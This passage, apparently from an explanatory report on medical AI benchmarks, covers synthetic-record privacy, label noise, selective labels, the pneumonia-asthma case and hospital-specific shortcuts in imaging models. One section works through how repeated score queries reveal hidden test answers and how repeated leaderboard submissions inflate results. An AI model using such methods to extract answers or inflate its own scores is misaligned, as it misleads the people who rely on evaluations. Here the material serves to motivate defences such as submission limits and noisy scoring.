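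That example looks more like a good guess than memorised text. The study didn't include a model that had never seen the notes, so nobody knows how many of the 27 matches would have occurred anyway. The key phrases are a bigger problem because they came directly from the private notes, and the guarantee for the trained model doesn't cover synthetic notes written from them. When the researchers switched off the filter on the phrases, the number of affected notes rose to between 257 and 323 for the two Llama models. The study is a good reason to check synthetic notes for identifiers before release, but weak evidence about how much the models memorised.

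### What synthetic records lose

A synthetic note may also be a poor substitute for the original. At ε = 1, Llama 3.1's notes contained only 22% of the key phrases it was given, and GPT-2's contained 5%. These figures count only exact matches, so they miss reworded phrases. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test whether the notes were useful for a clinical task.

Miranda and colleagues instead applied differential privacy to the text itself, randomly swapping words for similar ones. They wanted to train a model on the altered notes to recognise drug side effects. At the stricter settings, fewer than ten of the marked links between drugs and disorders survived, too few to train on. Usefulness peaked at an ε of around 512, although they acknowledge that the theoretical privacy guarantee fades above 10. Both privacy and usefulness improved when a language model removed identifiers before the words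 were swapped.

A more basic problem with testing on synthetic records is that their outcomes, such as a patient's death, come from whatever the generator learned rather than from real illness. A system therefore scores well by agreeing with the generator, including about its mistakes. Differential privacy also weakens rare patterns, because it limits the influence of any one record. If only two of the example hospital's 10,000 admissions involved a certain drug reaction, a differentially private generator should hardly reproduce it, even though a doctor may especially want help with such a case. Generated notes may also lack the contradictions, late entries and copied errors that make real files hard to use.

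Synthetic records are better suited to preparing for a test than to serving as its data. Before the test runs on real records, a developer can use synthetic ones to check that its software reads the hospital's format. The mock files in a double-blind evaluation serve a similar purpose.

### How repeated scores reveal the answers

Keeping the answers on a server doesn't protect them if a user can submit predictions as often as they like. Suppose a test has four patients, and the server returns only the number of correct predictions.

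| Submission | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | survived | survived | survived | survived | 2 |
| B | died | survived | survived | survived | 3 |
| C | survived | died | survived | survived | 1 |
| D | survived | survived | died | survived | 1 |

Changing patient 1 to "died" raised the score, so patient 1 died. The same change for patients 2 and 3 lowered it, so they survived. Submission A showed that exactly two patients survived, so patient 4 died. Four scores revealed all four outcomes, and 2,000 submissions would reveal the outcomes of all 2,000 test admissions at the example hospital. Anyone who can recognise one of the patients would then learn whether that patient survived.

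Repeated scoring can mislead even when nobody is trying to recover the answers. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one developer had tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. Suppose 27 models each have an 80% chance of answering any item correctly, with independent errors, and each takes a 400-item test. The highest score will be about 84%.

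Platforms therefore limit submissions, and *MedBench v4* also changes the test items. Rounding the score helps a little, but a user can get around it by changing a hundred predictions at once.

The hospital can also make each score differentially private. One patient can change the number of correct predictions by at most one, so random noise with an average size of ten correct answers gives ε = 0.1 for each score. On 2,000 items, this noise moves the score by about half a percentage point on average, which is less than the uncertainty from testing only 2,000 patients. The ε values add up, so ten scores use a total of 1 and a hundred use 10. The hospital can cap the total and stop scoring when it reaches the cap.

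### Who checks a private benchmark?

This secrecy makes the benchmark itself hard to check. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because its engineers could read the tasks, but nobody outside the example hospital can read its records. Even an honest hospital could use a wrong label for years without learning of the error.

Wohnig and colleagues object that the owner of a private benchmark alone decides who may take it, which items to replace and how to score them. The owner could favour one developer, even by accident. Suppose two models are equally capable, each able to solve half of all possible tasks. If the owner keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will look far better. A private benchmark can also stagnate when its owner loses interest or funding, while people continue to cite its scores.

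An outside audit is the best option for patient records, because the auditor can work inside the hospital and no records have to leave. The audit can be small. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 items has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, so if the auditor finds none, the true error rate is probably below about 5%. The auditor should draw the sample, because a hospital could avoid the doubtful items. The auditor should also publish the number of errors found. The hospital still has some influence if it chooses and pays the auditor.

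A small public sample lets developers see the format and argue about the scoring rule. But each published item exposes a patient, and if the hospital includes only patients who consent, the sample may not represent the other patients. Publishing retired items works for programming tasks but not for hospital records, which are still private after the test.

The hospital can publish aggregate checks at much less risk, as long as it leaves out very small groups. Useful checks include the share of patients who died, how often two clinicians agreed on a label, and the score of a simple rule. In the database benchmark by Grynets and colleagues, a rule based only on the length of a description did about as well as the AI judges. By publishing a figure like that, the hospital could warn outsiders who can't read the items. Aggregate checks can't show which labels are wrong, so they complement an audit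 but can't replace it.

Federated evaluation spreads authority more widely because no single hospital holds all the records or produces all the scores. The committee still chooses the task and scoring code, but it can publish both without revealing anything about a patient.

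## When the recorded decision is used as the right answer

An auditor checking a sample of the example hospital's labels needs to know what makes a label correct. This is easy for death before discharge, but much harder for a diagnosis, a ruling or a choice of drug.

### Four things a record can contain

Suppose a patient's potassium rises to a dangerous level at hour 10. That is what was true. The laboratory reports the result at hour 12, and it becomes part of what was known when a doctor reads it at hour 14. The doctor orders treatment, which is what was done. After discharge, a coder leaves the potassium problem off the bill, which is the record of what was billed.

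A benchmark builder who wants to ask "Did this patient have high potassium?" could take the label from the blood test, the treatment order or the bill. For the same patient, the first two can give "yes" while the bill gives "no". Even the blood test can be wrong, because blood cells that burst in the sample tube can make a normal potassium level look high. The builder can therefore only choose the record that comes closest to the truth.

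### Diagnosis codes compared with blood tests

Billing codes are a popular source of labels because they are already in a standard format. Researchers tested them against blood results from 59,298 admissions to Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, and from 24,639 children's and 159,985 adult admissions at Stanford. They chose seven conditions that a blood test can define: acute kidney injury, high potassium, low sodium, low blood sugar, anaemia, a shortage of platelets, and a shortage of a type of white blood cell.

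Specificity, the share of admissions without the condition that lacked the code, averaged 98%. Sensitivity, the share of admissions with the condition that had the code, averaged only 20%. Some of the missing codes are not mistakes, because the averages cover results from barely abnormal to severe, and a slightly low sodium level may not warrant a diagnosis.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have high potassium, and the codes have exactly these average error rates. Coders mark 20 of the 100 and about 14 of the other 900. On a test that uses the codes as the right answers, a model that classifies all 1,000 patients correctly matches the codes for 20 + 886 = 906 of them and scores 90.6%. A program that always answers "no" scores 96.6%.

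The codes also depended heavily on the hospital. The odds that a child's admission had a code for high potassium were 18 times as high at Stanford as in Toronto, although the two hospitals' blood results were much more similar. Laboratory labels are also imperfect, because an abnormal result is recorded only if someone orders the test, and the Toronto hospital ran fewer tests per day.

### Random errors

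Label noise means errors in the reference answers. Its effect is easiest to calculate when the errors are random. Suppose each label on a two-way question is wrong with probability e, regardless of how hard the question is, and a model's true accuracy is a. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right. It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong ones must match. Its observed accuracy is therefore

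a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, and a perfect one scores 90%.

The same formula can be written as e + a(1 − 2e), so random noise shrinks every difference between models to 1 − 2e of its true size. Here a gap of five points becomes four. The better model still scores higher on average, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A builder who knows the error rate can calculate the true accuracy as (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.95.

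The shrinkage makes the comparison less precise. When two models answer the same items, the number of items needed to detect a difference grows with the square of the shrinkage. This test shrinks differences to 0.8 of their size, so it needs 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many items.

### Repeated errors

Errors in real records are often systematic. If a hospital regularly gives one type of infection the wrong code, a model can learn the mistake and get credit for repeating it. Suppose such cases make up 10 of a test's 100 items, and the other 90 labels are correct. A model that gives the correct code every time would score 90%, while one that repeats the hospital's mistake could score 100%.

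| Model | Items it gets right | Score against the records |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the hospital on every item | 90 | 100 |
| Copies half of the hospital's mistakes | 95 | 95 |
| Is always right | 100 | 90 |

The ranking is now reversed, and adding more items of the same kind makes the wrong result look more certain. A model trained on the hospital's own files is the most likely to learn the hospital's mistakes, so this kind of error favours local models over outside ones. Similarly, the faulty software tests in SWE-bench Verified rewarded models that remembered the original fix.

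Judges' decisions can have the same problem. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct by defendants awaiting trial. The estimate doesn't show what share of their decisions was wrong, but a benchmark that used those decisions as answers would reward a model for making the same mistakes.

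A builder can't find such errors by studying the labels alone. If a hospital's files contain fewer heart attack diagnoses for women than for men, women may have had fewer heart attacks, or doctors may have missed more of theirs. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that no one can tell which from records of ordinary care without outside help, such as expert review or a second outcome that doesn't depend on the same decision. The builder might, for example, check whether undiagnosed women later died of heart disease more often than undiagnosed men.

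Documentation at least shows users which labels to examine. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, published as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, dataset makers should state who chose the labels and how they produced them. They should also flag labels that depend on someone's discretion or stand in for something else, such as the cost of a patient's care used to represent the patient's need for it.

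### Outcomes that a decision prevented

For some people, the record can't contain the outcome. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains that this makes prediction models harder to evaluate, because the people with known outcomes are not a random sample. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of the same problem in medical testing, hiring, lending, financial audits and content moderation. A bank, for instance, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

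The missing outcomes change what the test measures. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such data predicts what a person will do given that a human decision-maker has already made a particular judgement about them, rather than what people in general will do.

If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and a model correctly predicts for 560 of them whether they will return to court, its accuracy on the released defendants is 80%. Nobody knows whether the 300 detained defendants, for whom a second opinion would matter most, would have returned. The model's accuracy on all 1,000 could therefore be anywhere from 56%, if it is wrong about every detained defendant, to 86%, if it is right about all of them.

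Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested five ways of handling missing outcomes in 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from 2016 to 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear in court. Among those denied bail, the figure was 0.01%, mainly because they were in jail.

| What the researchers did with detained defendants | What this assumes |
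|---|---|
| Kept the recorded label, "appeared" | They would also have appeared if released |
| Relabelled all of them "failed to appear" | The judge was right about every one |
| Left them out | They were no different from released defendants |
| Left them out, but gave more weight to released defendants who resembled them | The data include everything that influenced the judge |
| Gave them labels based on the most similar released defendants | People with similar files behave similarly |

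Nobody can verify any of these assumptions from the records, yet the choice among them changed the models' predictions more than switching between three types of model did. The two methods that left out detained defendants produced almost the same predictions, so the extra weighting made little difference.

The comparison between labels and model types may not hold for other tasks, because all the models were weak. On defendants with known outcomes, the correlation between prediction and outcome was about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three models that find little signal can't differ much. The researchers' suggestion to use the first two methods together is more widely useful. Neither is believable by itself, but they give a low and a high estimate, and a conclusion that holds under both doesn't depend on the guess.

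Another partial solution is to compare strict and lenient judges. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, and the strict one releases 70, six of whom fail to appear in court. An evaluator can have a model choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to detain. The outcomes of the other 70 are known, so if only four of them failed to appear, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. This still doesn't show whether the ten defendants the lenient judge detained would have appeared if released.

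Statisticians are still improving such methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who clarify the shortcuts that evaluators currently use and demonstrate better estimates on a real criminal justice case.

### Pneumonia and asthma

A recorded outcome can be correct and still lead to a dangerous conclusion. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

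*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that followed the model's prediction might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

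The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a visible weight. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. It could have corrected the asthma error, but it couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, for example, a network might have learned to predict a lower pneumonia risk for them.

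Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that displays the effect of each factor as a graph. They used data from 14,199 patients in the project, about 11% of whom had died. The model again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Their remedy was to delete the asthma effect or have an expert redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

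In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead object that this repair treats the wrong problem. The original model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, but the hospitals wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but that assumption was false for patients with asthma.

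The two sides disagree about whether editing the model is enough, but their views are closer than the dispute suggests. An abstract for Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* also states that patients with asthma have a lower risk, but only with fast and aggressive treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care.

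Lasko, Strobl and Stead have the better argument. If hospitals almost never sent pneumonia patients with asthma home, the records can't show how many would have died at home. An expert can be confident that asthma should raise the risk, but has to guess by how much. The graphs are still valuable because people might not have noticed the problem without them.

For a benchmark, this problem is worse than ordinary label noise because an audit of the labels would not detect it. Every label in the pneumonia data could be correct, and a test based on those labels would still score the unrepaired model above the repaired one, because the unrepaired model predicts the recorded deaths better. The builder has to compare what the labels record with the decision that the score will support.

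### Ways to get better answers

Builders have several alternatives to taking a recorded decision at face value, and each leaves some errors in place.

| Source of the answer | What it corrects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judge each case again | one person's mistake | mistakes that most experts share |
| A list or range of accepted answers | penalties for reasonable alternatives | a good answer that nobody listed |
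| A laboratory result | careless or incomplete coding | patients whom nobody tested |
| A later outcome, such as a return to hospital | reliance on the first doctor's opinion | treatment that changed the outcome |
| A check against published medical knowledge | medically impossible answers | plausible answers that are wrong for this patient |

Expert review is the obvious choice for small tests, but if each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing the example hospital's 2,000 test admissions once would take about 667 hours. Experts also make mistakes, as when the annotators at Texas Children's Hospital missed identifiers, so a careful builder has at least two people judge each case separately and a third settle disagreements.

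### How PhysicianBench got its answers

*PhysicianBench*, a Stanford test of AI agents that work in a patient record system, combines a recorded opinion with expert review and flexible scoring. Its answers come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question to a specialist. The specialist reads the patient's file and recommends tests, treatment or a referral. The team used 185 such cases to make 100 tasks in 21 medical fields.

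The team drafted the instructions, a reference solution and the scoring checks for each task with help from a language model. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the drafts, spending about 20 minutes per task in each session. The language model revised the drafts based on their comments, and physicians approved or rejected every change.

These physicians, whom the paper calls "second-tier reviewers", had to confirm that each task matched the specialist's original answer, made medical sense and contained nothing unsafe. They didn't answer the cases themselves. Most worked in internal medicine, and none came from a haematology or endocrinology department, although those two fields had the most tasks. The review should therefore catch drafting errors and dangerous advice, but is less likely to catch a specialist's questionable judgement. Catching that would require a second specialist to answer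 the same question without seeing the first reply.

The scoring leaves some room for alternatives. When the agent has to prescribe a drug, for example, a program can accept any dose within a range. A language model grades written reasoning as pass, partial or fail. But an agent completes a task only if it passes all of the task's checks, an average of 6.7 per task. If an agent passed each check with 90% probability, independently of the others, it would complete only about half the tasks (0.9^6.7 = 0.49).

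That helps explain the results. GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested in May 2026, completed 46% of the tasks. When it and Claude Opus 4.6 failed a reasoning check, they had usually left out a detail, such as a dose or a plan for monitoring the patient, and had rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. Some of these omissions are serious. Others may be points that a different specialist would also have left out, but only a second set of answers could show how many.

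In one task, the specialist's reply was more specific than the coded diagnosis. A 69-year-old woman's file contained the code for "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", meaning her adrenal glands produced too little hormone for a reason the code doesn't give. According to the reference answer, she had the secondary form, in which the body still makes enough of the hormone that controls salt. Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the primary form and recommended a drug to replace that hormone. She didn't need the drug, and it could have raised her blood pressure. A benchmark that used the code as its answer would have marked either form as correct.

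### A million items without a million reviews

Expert review doesn't scale to very large tests. In *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) generated 960,067 questions from MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and a private database from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Reviewing every question once, at 20 minutes each, would take about 320,000 hours.

They automated the work in four steps:

1. A medical language model reads the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions from a hospital stay and proposes a relation between two of them, such as "insulin treats high blood sugar".
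2. A program looks the relation up in SemMedDB, a database of statements that software has extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. It keeps the relation only if it finds support and no contradiction.
3. The language model adds a short explanation and wrong answer options, some of which come from other patients' records.
4. The program removes any wrong option that SemMedDB links to the patient's listed conditions, since that option might also be correct.

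The surviving relations become questions about a missing diagnosis, a treatment, or a diagnosis at the patient's next stay. Each relation yields up to 16 questions, which differ in wording and in the number of answer options. The 960,067 questions therefore come from at least 60,000 relations and provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

The database check helps catch invented medical facts, but it doesn't show that the answer was right for the patient. SemMedDB may confirm that insulin treats high blood sugar, but it has no information about whether this patient needed insulin or would have done better with another drug. A wrong diagnosis entered by a coder would pass if it was medically plausible. An unusual but excellent decision could fail because no abstract mentions it, so the check can make the answers more conventional than the records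 they came from.

The diagnosis task also resembles a doctor's work less than its name suggests. The model sees some of the billing codes from a stay and has to pick another code from the same stay. This tests knowledge of which conditions occur together, while a doctor has to find a diagnosis from symptoms and test results.

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 31 models, at 70.9%. The models averaged 69% on treatments, 55% on missing diagnoses and 47% on the next stay. Larger and newer models did better, and scores fell as the number of options rose. Xie and colleagues regard both patterns as evidence that the benchmark is reliable. The second is weak evidence, because going from four options to six lowers the score for random guessing from 25% to 17% even if the answer key is wrong.

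The first pattern, a sensible ranking of models, is also inconclusive, because a test of general ability with medical vocabulary could produce it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often as similar as rankings on tests of the same capability. A stronger check would be for clinicians to read the records of a random sample of the original hospital stays and answer the questions themselves.

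### Records made to satisfy a rule

Hospitals produce billing codes to get paid, and many institutions keep other records because regulators require them. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ask when such records can support a comparison between AI systems, using self-driving cars as their example.

California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and every disengagement, which is when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. Miles per disengagement is a poor way to rank these companies, because one that tests on quiet roads can go further between disengagements than one that tests in a busy city, even if its software is worse. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison.

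Federal crash reports have different gaps. Several reports can describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. The reports also leave out miles driven, so a company may report more crashes simply because it has more cars on the road. Lin and colleagues consider a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars to be stronger evidence, because it compares crashes per mile with those of human drivers. That comparison still depends on whether the human drivers used similar roads in similar conditions.

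Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators start with the claim they want to make, then work out which evidence would support it. Evaluators have to show that the recorded event reflects the ability in question, state how many opportunities there were for it to occur, describe the conditions, and explain how events enter the record and who controls the data. Lin and colleagues argue for this approach but haven't tested it in an experiment.

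The same questions apply to a hospital. Suppose a regulator requires the example hospital to report every patient who falls, and a builder wants to use those reports to test whether an AI system can predict falls. One ward reports 20 falls and another reports five. The first ward may be more dangerous, have more patients, or have nurses who report minor slips that nurses on the other ward don't report. If the builder counts patient-days on each ward and checks a sample of nursing notes for unreported falls, the reports can become usable labels. Without those checks, the test measures how well a system predicts fall reports.

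### When agreement with practice is the right target

Sometimes the user wants to predict the recorded decision itself. A lawyer advising a client on whether to settle needs to know how the court will probably rule, including the effect of any bias the judges have. A hospital planning its bed capacity needs to predict which patients its doctors will admit, even if some of those admissions are unnecessary. For these purposes, the recorded decision is the right answer, and a model that corrected the institution's mistakes would be less useful.

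A recorded decision can also be a better guide than the recorded outcome. The pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe because they survived, but the doctors' decisions to send them to intensive care showed that they were in danger. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes that a model can learn from experts' decisions where outcomes are missing, provided that the experts consistently make the same decision about a certain type of case and there is good reason to think that their consistency comes from expertise.

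Consistency alone doesn't make recorded decisions right, because experts can share a habit or a prejudice. If every judge in a court detains the same kind of defendant, there are no outcomes that could prove them wrong. Relabelling all detained defendants as "failed to appear", as in one of the Pennsylvania experiments, builds the assumption that the judges were right into the data. Steging and Zbiegień warn that this assumption can become self-fulfilling, because a model trained on past detentions recommends more of them, and these become the training data for the next model.

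A builder can test how well a hospital's decisions work as an answer key by asking independent clinicians to review a sample of cases in which a model and the hospital disagreed. The clinicians see both answers without being told which is the hospital's. If they prefer the model's answer in 30 of 50 cases, the hospital's decisions are a poor answer key for the cases that separate good models from bad ones. The sample should also include cases in which the model and the hospital agreed, because a model trained on the hospital's records may have learned the same mistakes.

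## How a site's habits become shortcuts

Even if every reference answer is correct, a model can reach them in a way that works only at the hospital that supplied the records. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the test data for reasons unrelated to the ability the builder wants to measure.

Unlike leakage, a shortcut uses information the model would also have in real use. A patient's ward, for example, is in the record system from the first hours, so a model can use it without drawing on information from after the prediction. But the ward may predict the patient's risk of death only at that hospital.

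Zhang and colleagues found pathology benchmarks that shared hospitals but no patients with their training data. They use "leakage" for both this overlap and the shortcut that lets a model benefit from it. It helps to distinguish the two, since the overlap comes from how the builder split the data, while the shortcut is a pattern the model can use, such as a laboratory's way of staining tissue.

### A ward that predicts death

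Suppose the example hospital sends its frailest patients to ward 7B, and every patient's ward code is in the system by hour 24. The 2,000 test admissions include 60 deaths.

| Ward | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 200 | 40 |
| All others | 1,800 | 20 |

A program that reads only the ward code rates everyone in 7B high risk and everyone else low risk. It rates 40 of the 60 patients who died as high risk (67%) and 1,780 of the 1,940 survivors as low risk (92%). With only two risk levels, AUROC is the average of these two percentages, or 0.79. A model that had learned to recognise failing organs from blood tests could get the same score.

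The hospital's test score can't distinguish the two models. The training and test admissions come from the same wards, so the code works equally well in both. Splitting by patient doesn't help, because the pattern comes from the ward, not from individual patients. A date check finds nothing wrong either. Testing on 20,000 admissions instead of 2,000 would only make the estimate of 0.79 more precise.

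At another hospital, 7B might be the maternity ward. If the ward has 200 of that hospital's 2,000 admissions but only one of its 60 deaths, the program's AUROC there is 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The program would also fail at the first hospital if the managers moved the frail patients to ward 5A.

### How the site gets into the data

In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead explain such failures with a causal diagram centred on a chain from causes (C) to the disease (Z) to its effects (E). In a heart attack, the causes include a clot that blocks an artery, the disease is the death of heart muscle, and the effects include chest pain and enzymes released into the blood.

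Doctors usually can't observe this chain directly. A model receives only observations (O), such as laboratory results, X-rays, notes and billing codes. The site (T) affects these observations in several ways:

1. It changes how common the causes are, because diet, genes and environment vary between places.
2. Its staff decide what to measure and when. These decisions, such as a doctor's order for a troponin test, are the diagram's selection variables (S).
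3. Its instruments, chemicals, staff and financial incentives affect what each measurement looks like in the record.

The model then estimates P(Y | O), the probability of the label Y given the observations O. The observations depend on the site, so a powerful model with enough data can infer the site from them and use what it has learned about that site's patients and habits. If the model could use the true causes C and effects E instead, the site would add no information about the disease, and P(Y | C, E) would be the same everywhere.

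The ward code depends on both the patient's frailty and the hospital's habit of sending frail patients to 7B. The model cannot learn from the hospital's own data that frailty would matter at any hospital but the habit is local. Lasko, Strobl and Stead define a site as a place and a time, so the same hospital a few years later counts as a different site.

The diagram shows how a model can detect the site, but not how often this happens. Lasko, Strobl and Stead know of no experiment that compares the damage from built-in differences between sites with that from ordinary mistakes, such as leakage.

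### X-rays that reveal their hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that a neural network can identify where a chest X-ray came from. The study used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify the source was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and each hospital's tokens look different, but the network didn't need them to identify the source. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

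Knowing the hospital helped greatly in guessing the diagnosis, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A pneumonia model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on that set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of its combined score therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

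To test this explanation, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
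| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the model scored at those two hospitals and the lower it scored in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the rise at the other two hospitals is large and clear.

Zech and colleagues also found a real case like ward 7B. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set from Mount Sinai was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they later looked through the images by hand.

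The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) describes a more extreme case from the COVID-19 pandemic. Some datasets for detecting the disease on X-rays took all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so a model could get a perfect score by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues trained models on such data and found that the models relied on cues like text markers and the patient's position. The models' accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for models trained on a dataset from a single region, which the team had expected to contain fewer of these cues.

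### Laboratory signatures on tissue slides

The X-ray networks are outdated, but much newer models have the same weakness. The best recent evidence comes from slides of tumour tissue, which look different depending on how each laboratory preserves, stains and scans them.

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues examined slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas for *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021). For six types of cancer, a network identified the source hospital with an AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998. A model given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the network's performance.

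The researchers then trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours. An ordinary split of the data put slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, while a stricter split kept each hospital's slides in one set. Of the 56 characteristics the networks could predict with the ordinary split, 51 became harder to predict with the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. For breast cancer patients' ancestry, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, almost the level of chance. The networks had apparently learned which hospitals treated which populations. Predictions of tumour grade and the main breast cancer types, which pathologists can judge under a microscope, barely changed.

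Some of the drops may have other causes. Several of the mutations were rare, so their scores could have changed by chance. The stricter split can also hide a true biological link that occurs at only one hospital.

Pathology models have since grown much larger. Developers now build on foundation models, which learn general features from huge slide collections and turn each image into a vector. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten of them on 2,000 image patches from five types of cancer and five sources. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar vectors, then calculated a robustness index for the whole set:

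robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) ÷ (neighbours from the same hospital)

If 30 of a typical patch's 50 neighbours show the same cancer and 40 come from the same hospital, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the vectors of another model, Phikon-v2, could identify the hospital with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. When a classifier that relied on Phikon-v2's nearest neighbours got the cancer wrong, the closest misleading neighbour came from the patch's own hospital more than 95% of the time. That figure would be 20% if the hospital had no influence.

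*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found the problem in every model. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the hospital could be identified from the models' vectors with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related test for prostate cancer models, reports that the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on this team's revised index and that none achieved full robustness.

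Further training can at least partly fix the problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised ten models' average on the revised index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before this training, Phikon-v2's vectors for one set of lymph node images clustered by hospital, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they clustered by whether cancer was present instead of by hospital, even though none of those hospitals had supplied images for the extra training. But clustering reveals only the strongest patterns, so a classifier trained to identify the hospital might still succeed.

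Language models can inherit these signatures. Zhang and colleagues point out that in models that answer questions about slides, the language part is usually trained on vectors from an image model that stays fixed. This training can change how much attention the language part gives to the hospital's signature but can't remove the signature from the vectors.

Written notes probably contain similar shortcuts, since templates vary between wards and hospitals. If every admission note from ward 7B begins with the same frailty checklist, a language model can identify the ward even after the builder deletes the ward code.

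### When a test's timing predicts more than its result

The times of laboratory tests also reflect hospital routines. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to see what predicted three-year survival. For each type of test, they compared a model that used the result with one that used the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of that type). Both models also used the patient's age, sex and race. For 174 types of test, the result, the timing or both improved on predictions from those basic details alone, and the timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

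A test ordered at night can reveal that a doctor was worried about the patient. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm survived more often even when their count was abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the difference.

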